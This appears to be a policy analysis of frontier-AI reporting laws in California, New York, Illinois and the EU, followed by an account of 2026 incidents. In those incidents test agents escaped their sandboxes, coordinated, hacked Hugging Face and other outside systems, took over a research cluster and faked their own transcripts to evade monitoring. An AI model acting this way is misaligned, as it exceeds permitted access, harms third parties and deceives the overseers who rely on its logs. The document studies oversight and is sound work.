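The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires only "large frontier developers" to send the state confidential summaries of risk. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

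The count of calculations includes the original training and every later round. A laboratory that trains a finished frontier model to stop refusing requests therefore has another frontier model, even if the extra training took very little computing. Without this rule, a company could have counted only the extra training and argued that its helpful-only version fell below the threshold.

Because coverage starts with training, the law also applies to models that nobody outside the company has used. But a developer only has to publish a report when it "deploys" a model, which means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing a model mainly so that someone can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. OpenAI could therefore give SecureBio a helpful-only version of Astra without publishing a report on that version. Anthropic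 does appear to have to publish a report on Mythos 5.1, because approved organisations use it for their own work. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

The threshold is based on computing power, which is only a rough guide to danger. The law also leaves out specialised models, such as one trained only on DNA sequences, even if they could help someone make a weapon. The legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models might become dangerous and need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, recommend any changes, and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. This is an improvement on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, which are rarely revised, although the department can only recommend changes.

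### A summary every three months

Every three months, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

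Because the law requires a summary of "any" assessment, a company that made none would have nothing to summarise. The law partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage the risks of internal use. A company that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law. But the company writes the framework, so it largely decides how often and how thoroughly it assesses those risks.

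Suppose Brackwell, the invented laboratory with three safeguards-off copies in two cities, sends in a two-page summary saying that it assessed internal use of its newest model, including a version without safeguards, and considers the risk low. If Brackwell hadn't mentioned that version, the official reading the summary wouldn't have learned that it exists. She still doesn't learn how many copies there are, where they are or which contractors have used them, because the law doesn't require Brackwell to report any of this. A copy that nobody runs might not appear, because the quarterly summary covers only internal use, even though the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model.

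The office must protect the summaries from intruders and limit access to staff who need to know what they contain. Californians can't obtain them through a public-records request. The California Legislature justified the exemption by finding that such documents could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is true of some summaries, but the exemption covers all of them, and no official has to decide whether releasing a particular one would do harm. The American rule on accidents with dangerous pathogens has the same fault.

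From 2027 the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised totals of the safety incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require totals for the summaries, so Californians may never learn how many companies filed them or how many were late. The Federal Select Agent Program publishes such figures for pathogen laboratories.

The law also expressly allows the office and the state's Attorney General to pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The office may have other legal grounds for sharing them, but a hesitant official could read the omission as a reason not to pass on a worrying summary.

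### Blacked-out passages

Companies may black out parts of the frameworks and reports they publish, but only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe what kind of material was removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows. The company must keep the removed material for five years.

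The duty to explain each redaction is useful because readers can at least tell what kind of information is missing. A note that a company removed two pages on attack methods to stop criminals copying them is more informative than a black rectangle or an unmarked cut.

However, no official routinely checks the redactions. The law doesn't entitle the Office of Emergency Services to the full text, even though the office must keep other secrets for the same companies. The Attorney General could seek the full text during an investigation, and the five-year rule means it should still exist. Unless that happens, the company alone decides whether something is a trade secret.

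California had considered stricter rules in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and given the Attorney General access to unredacted safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then convened the working group whose advice shaped the new bill, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

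### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was softened in a similar way. An earlier text, summarised in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), required a yearly independent audit and gave state officials access to unredacted safety plans. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, is closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and published reports as identical.

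The main difference is that New York has created a specialised overseer, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It is part of the state's Department of Financial Services and can make rules. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that large developers have to register with DIGIT, help fund it and file a disclosure statement at least every two years. They also send it their assessments of catastrophic risk every quarter. DIGIT may share these assessments with other authorities, and its annual public report will summarise incidents and include observations about the safety of frontier models.

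New York's DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week after the portal opened, New York's Attorney General announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI law.

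The register lists companies. Unlike the federal register of pathogen laboratories, it doesn't include an inventory of what they hold.

New York has also founded a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the centre is backed by $55 million in donations and capital. With that money, it could hire people who can recognise a poor assessment, which a disaster agency might find difficult. But the main duties listed in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) don't include giving the centre a model, so it may have to rely on companies' invitations or on versions anyone can buy.

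Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires independent audits of compliance from 2028. An auditor may see internal records that never reach a state official. An audit will be less useful if the company's framework contains only vague promises, because the auditor will probably find that the company kept them.

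### Europe's model reports

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company with such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights, along with the machines and buildings that hold them.

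A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Arab 48 reports that the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must give a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report describes how the company made the model, what it can do and how the company's own staff use it. It covers the versions the company sells or uses and how their safeguards differ, so it should include any helpful-only version in use. It explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and includes any reports from outside evaluators.

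Along with its conclusions, the company must report at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a company reports that its model gave useless answers about nerve agents, officials can read some of the answers and judge for themselves. The company draws the samples, so a dishonest company could pick flattering examples and call them random. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for a numbered list of tests and choosing the numbers itself.

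Officials receive the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. That exception could matter for work like Anthropic's with the American nuclear weapons agency. The company has to publish only what is needed to assess or reduce the risks, which may be just a summary without commercial secrets or details that would weaken the safeguards.

The closest thing to an inventory in the code is in its security appendix, under which signatories are to keep a secure internal register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. If Brackwell had signed, its register should list all three copies. The register stays with the company, which avoids creating another central list of locations for a thief to target. The Commission could ask to see it when checking the company's security.

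### Models that never reach the market

Europe's rules are much weaker for a model that a company never releases. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a separate article excludes pre-release research and testing. A laboratory that trained a model from scratch to study deception, and did not offer it to anyone in Europe, would probably not have to report it to the EU.

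The Act may, however, cover a safeguards-off version of a model already on sale. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model from the start of its main training run as part of one life cycle, before and after release. On that reading, a helpful-only version of Astra counts as the same model, so OpenAI must assess its risks and protect its weights. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has likewise defended the Act as covering a model's whole life cycle.

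The Act's coverage is least clear for a powerful model that a company keeps for its own staff and relies on to build its products. The preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a chatbot's code might well count as essential to the chatbot, though the company could argue that its engineers would manage without the model, only more slowly. The preamble guides courts but doesn't create duties by itself, so it is uncertain whether the Act covers such a model.

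European and California reports are also due at different times. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it internally for six months and starts selling it in July. Europe's full model report is due in July, though the European Commission may learn of the model earlier because the AI Act requires notice within two weeks of the model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or of the company learning that it will. By July, California should already have received two quarterly summaries that cover the model's internal use. California's law is weaker than Europe's in most respects, but it is better suited to models that companies use only internally.

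### What Brussels can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can require a provider to hand over documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

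If the answers aren't good enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including the source code, through an interface or other technical means. Officials can interview employees during an investigation, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments.

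These powers concern a particular model. An official who already knows about a version with its safeguards off can ask to test it, but finding a version that the company left out of its report would be much harder. Article 92 doesn't mention entering buildings or searching computers, and many of the relevant computers are in the United States.

In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or order the company to withdraw or recall it. This would protect European customers, but the laboratory would still have the weights on its computers.

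Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model, even if the model has done no harm.

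These powers come with a duty of secrecy under Article 78, which binds the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act. They must protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. They may request only the information they strictly need, must secure it against intruders and must delete it when they no longer need it. A deletion rule would also have been useful for the American register of chemical sites, whose files stayed online after the programme lapsed.

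The Commission sent its first binding requests at the end of August, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Some requests covered safety and security, including outside evaluations, monitoring after release, and protection against physical, human and AI-related threats. Others covered copyright and training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, but did not name them. cash.ch later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

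It is unclear how many companies had to answer the security questions. Mondaq gives the figure of more than 30 for the copyright requests, while Arab 48 reports that more than 30 companies replied about safety and security. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The Commission could publish the number of companies it asked about security without exposing anyone's defences.

The table compares California, New York and the EU, assuming that a company in the EU has signed the code of practice.

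| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a safeguards-off version | Only if a risk summary mentions it | Only if a risk summary mentions it | Yes, if the company uses it and sells another version |
| Location of copies | Not required | Not required | In the company's own register, which officials could request |
| How the company made it | Not required | Not required | Described in the model report |
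| Test results | Summarised if part of an internal-use assessment | Summarised if part of an internal-use assessment | Reported with samples |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office |
| Can the overseer inspect? | The law gives it no such power | Not among the main duties | It can demand documents and test a model |
| What the public sees | Frameworks, release reports, yearly incident totals | Frameworks, release reports, DIGIT's yearly report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

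### Changes in Washington since October

Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating on 1 December whether Congress should override state AI laws. The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

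As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her party takes control of the House in January.

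The Trump administration has tried to limit state laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department team to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal rules override conflicting state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's measures is a statute. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the administration's voluntary system for examining new models asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with each one before release.

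California's law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A secret defence contract could therefore remove a model from state reporting, and state officials might not find out. California has no equivalent of the IAEA's rule that a country must still report the total amount of exempted submarine fuel.

### Earlier plans for an early warning

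The federal government briefly had a more demanding system. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report their plans, their test results, who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they protected the weights. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations. These requirements came closer to a register of holdings than any of the later state laws. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

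In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed more lasting arrangements, in which developers would report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society. Developers could use each other's findings to manage their own risks, and governments could write better-targeted rules.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues, proposes a narrower scheme, an early warning system for AI abilities that could be used for both attack and defence. Anyone who discovered such an ability would report it to a coordinator, who would pass important reports to people able to respond. If a laboratory found that its model could break into a common hospital computer system, for example, the coordinator could alert the manufacturer and the health authorities before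 criminals had a similar model. Security researchers already handle ordinary software flaws in much the same way.

Legislators adopted the confidential channel to government and made parts of it compulsory. They mostly left out the next step, getting warnings to someone who can act on them. New York has gone furthest by allowing, but not requiring, DIGIT to pass risk assessments to other authorities. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

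The laws are also slow for an early warning system. A laboratory that discovered a dangerous new ability in a model on 2 January might not have to report it to California until the end of March. The shorter deadline for incidents would not apply if nothing had gone wrong. A manufacturer could lose three months in which to fix its software.

### Penalties and unchecked summaries

Critics of the state laws can object that a confidential summary nobody checks is no more reliable than a press release. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence. The same argument applies to a laboratory's account of its own models. An official in California can notice that a summary is vague or contradicts the company's system card, but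 has no right under the law to see the assessment behind it.

California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements, in confidential summaries or public documents, about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A large developer that does so faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Tax authorities take a similar approach, accepting most declarations without an inspection and punishing the false ones they discover.

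Tax research suggests, however, that penalties work much better when someone else reports the same facts. In a Danish experiment, Henrik Kleven, Martin Knudsen and colleagues found that people hardly ever hid income that employers or banks also reported, but hid a substantial share of the income that only they reported (*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, 2011). A laboratory's quarterly summary is like self-reported income, because no one else reports the same facts.

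The small penalty is another weakness. The smallest company that owes California a summary earns almost $10 million a week. If it had a one in ten chance of being caught in a lie, the maximum penalty for one violation would cost it $100,000 on average, much less than a week's delay to a profitable product. A scandal would cost more, and several false summaries could count as several violations. At the same odds, a European company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk an average of €60 million.

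Employees could expose a false summary. California forbids developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the most serious risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The state's general whistleblower law protects other employees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But confidentiality makes such errors harder for employees to spot, because an engineer who knows about a fourth copy at Brackwell may never see the summary that left it out. If Brackwell had published the claim, any of its staff could have noticed the mistake.

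The threat of a penalty also does little about honest mistakes. California exempts a company's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair to a laboratory that has forgotten a backup disk, but nobody is required to look for the disk.

Penalties are a reasonable deterrent against inventing a test result, because a false result leaves records and several people usually know the true one. But they are a poor way to find out whether a company has reported every model it holds. California could make misleading summaries easier to detect, at little expense, by letting the Office of Emergency Services choose a few at random each year and read the full assessments behind them. The office would still see only what the company had assessed, but a company could no longer be sure that its full assessments would go unread.

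## What the AI test incidents of 2026 revealed

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI had never announced took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs an online platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the model and had no plans to release it, so outsiders had no reason to know it existed. California had by then been entitled to quarterly risk summaries from the largest AI developers for about six months. The attack and others that came to light over the following months are the best evidence so far of what can happen when only its developer oversees a dangerous model.

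### From the first note to the alert

The attack originated in ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that each require a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI gave the tasks to agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and work for long periods without a person directing each step. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no internet access.

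Similar restrictions had already failed in training runs that May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal system on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. One of the company's teams noticed this kind of activity late that month, but the leaders who later had to respond did not see its significance. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared system and it stopped working. Security staff removed some of the access the agents had gained, rebuilt the system and let testing resume. By 8 July agents were exchanging messages again.

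Over the next few days, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible when it published the news on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff traced the attack to the agents the next day. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face and published its first account on 21 July.

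In that account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the 19 July alert, but the statement left out what another team had seen in May and the security incident in early July. OpenAI may not have connected these events by then, but a reader could easily have concluded that the company's monitoring had worked. Five weeks later, OpenAI published a much fuller report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised it as a record of several warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

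OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their 91-page review came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

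*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

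The review also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the hidden codes and seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained each code.

About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of the unannounced research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as the reviewers could tell, neither was a helpful-only model. An inspector who asked OpenAI for a list of its helpful-only files would therefore have missed both. The danger came from running capable models with reduced safeguards in an environment that did not contain them.

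Wijk and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI had given them a complete set of transcripts. They chose 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and estimated that their transcripts covered well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. The OPCW does something similar when it compares the two governments' reports of a chemical shipment, but in this case both sets of records came from OpenAI.

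On the first two visits, the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI gave them a much larger set on the third visit. If the review had ended after a single two-day visit, as originally planned, they would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually reviewed.

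OpenAI controlled the scope of the review. It limited the period to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May and the agents' later takeover of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, and their behaviour and reasoning. The reviewers did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the reviewers had done a good job but had hardly addressed OpenAI's organisational failures.

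OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review, except a general description of its scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They deserve credit for saying so, and their admission confirms that depending on an invitation can influence even careful outsiders.

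Many transcripts were far too long for the three reviewers to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the reviewers did not catch for some time, and it often described an agent's behaviour too charitably. They couldn't rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading. The review's counts of agents and messages are probably sound, but its explanations of why particular agents acted as they did deserve more caution.

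The reviewers could not question the research model. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its researchers from using it. OpenAI therefore still holds the model, and the public has no independent confirmation of how many copies exist or where they are.

### Eighty-four days

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days. In another incident, an OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, but the Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) cites both incidents as a warning about what such agents could do to essential services.

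Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had left their testing environments and broken into three outside organisations, in breaches dating back to April, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Mission Local reports that Meta has publicised unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. The Meta case and a similar one at Google involved an outside testing firm.

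In the table, a dash marks a date that does not appear in these accounts. A company may still have given notice privately.

| Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI), July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | 20 or 21 July | By Hugging Face, no later than 16 July; by OpenAI, date not given | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
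| Medicare portal (OpenAI), 18 June | — | 10 September | 10 September | — |
| Three organisations (Anthropic), from April | — | — | — | July |
| German website (OpenAI), May | — | — | — | Early September, by Reuters |
| Meta and Google cases with an outside testing firm | — | — | — | Meta: summer 2026; Google: — |

The 84 days in the Medicare case combine the time OpenAI took to notice the access with the time it took to tell the government. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a reporting deadline would shorten the second. Under a rule like California's, which allows 15 days from discovery, a company that discovered an intrusion on day 80 could report it on day 84 and be well within the deadline. An overseer should therefore ask for the dates of both the event and its discovery.

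Reporting becomes more complicated when an outside firm runs the test. If an AI law covers only the company that trained the model, much as chemical declarations cover only the producer of a nerve agent, the outside firm may notice a breach but have no duty to report it. The law could make both companies responsible for reporting, though this would produce some duplicate reports.

In California, a company that suffers a data breach may have to disclose it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that a laboratory whose model causes the breach has no equivalent duty to tell the public. Victims are therefore often the first to disclose such a breach, and they can't disclose one they haven't noticed.

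### Whether the law required a report

California's SB 53, which created the quarterly summaries, also requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply the four definitions to the Hugging Face attack and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

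| Reportable incident | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | No, because the harm was far below the law's threshold |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
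| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Arguable |

The fourth category also requires that the deception happen outside a test designed to bring it out and that it demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August review answered much of that question. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had done extensive research on faking, editing or deleting their own transcripts, and had successfully faked some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. All the examples they found were small experiments. The evidence of deception is fairly strong because OpenAI uses transcripts to find out what its agents have done, although a lawyer for the company could argue that the agents meant to fool the scoring software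 rather than the company's monitoring.

KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the condition about tests differently, and their legal commentary seems more convincing, because the law excludes deception only in a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. The exclusion would fit an April experiment that KQED describes, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system.

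The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argue that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of a catastrophe on the scale the law describes. But OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. OpenAI thus came close to admitting that the risk was higher than people had thought, though not necessarily that it had risen "materially" in the legal sense.

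State officials decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He spoke 16 days before the evidence about faked transcripts was published. If OpenAI's 15 days to report ran from 20 July, the deadline was 4 August, before the reviewers had received their full set of transcripts. A company could therefore miss the deadline in good faith because it did not yet understand the incident. Officials would not have learned much from a report anyway, because such laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena.

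A late amendment to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Without the requirement of death or injury, the loss-of-control category would plainly have covered the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. New York and Illinois use the same definition as SB 53, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect in January.

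OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53. It proposes that developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it wouldn't obviously cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, because no third party was involved. However, OpenAI also asked for stronger protection of companies' internal systems.

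### What an earlier declaration would have changed

If OpenAI had been required to send an overseer a confidential declaration before the July tests, the declaration would have listed the models, including the unannounced one, and described the reduced safeguards, the isolation of the agents and the monitoring. It would also have included a phone number for someone with the authority to stop the tests.

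The entry about monitoring would probably have helped most. An overseer who read it would have seen that OpenAI was testing hacking skills with its usual filters off and without the software it used to monitor many other training runs, and could have asked why. OpenAI already had the software and made it compulsory for such tests after the attack, so the earlier omission seems to have been a choice that nobody had challenged.

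A declaration could also have helped identify the attacker. By 16 July, Hugging Face had told law enforcement about an attack by an autonomous AI agent. An official with a list of the cyber tests under way that week would have had only a few laboratories to call. OpenAI might then have found its agents up to four days earlier, before they took over its research cluster on 19 July. That assumes the overseer would have shared the list with investigators quickly. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict such sharing.

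If the law had required OpenAI to update the declaration when something went wrong, someone would have had to find out whether the agents were still isolated. The team that noticed the activity in May might then have reached the people who restarted the tests in July.

But a declaration can contain only what the laboratory knows or believes. OpenAI would probably have declared that the agents had no internet access, just as Dugway's staff labelled live anthrax as dead. Only an inspector with access to the logs would have had much chance of discovering the mistake. The declaration would not have strengthened the barriers around the agents, and because it would have been confidential, it would not have warned Hugging Face either.

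The existing channels were poorly suited to this model. OpenAI might have mentioned the tests in one of the quarterly summaries that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes, but the public can't find out whether it did. The voluntary federal system for examining models before release covers only some of them, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the criteria for choosing them are classified. Because the system is tied to release, it also has no natural point at which to examine a research model that its owner never plans to release.

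Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to focus more on unreleased models. They suggest that a company could send a simple notice soon after an incident and a full report once it has dealt with the problem. This would suit an event like the July attack, which took the company weeks to understand. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has also called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings. An overseer could check a company's reports against the log, although the company would still decide what went into it.

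### Repairs and a lawsuit

After the attack, OpenAI paused some training, isolated its test environments more strictly and began training its models to stop when a task proves impossible. The last measure addresses a specific cause of the attack, the tasks its models had been unable to solve. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

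OpenAI also requires the monitoring software whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. The most serious alerts summon staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

An incident on 20 September suggests that the repairs only partly worked. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, a great improvement on July, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. Either the alert did not count as one of the most serious, or staff did not follow the 30-minute rule.

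Several state governments have tried to learn more than OpenAI has published. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to the company on behalf of several states on 4 August, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). Bonta relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on SB 53.

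He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities he is suing could together owe up to $400,000. That is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, so an order to change its practices would matter far more to OpenAI than the fine.

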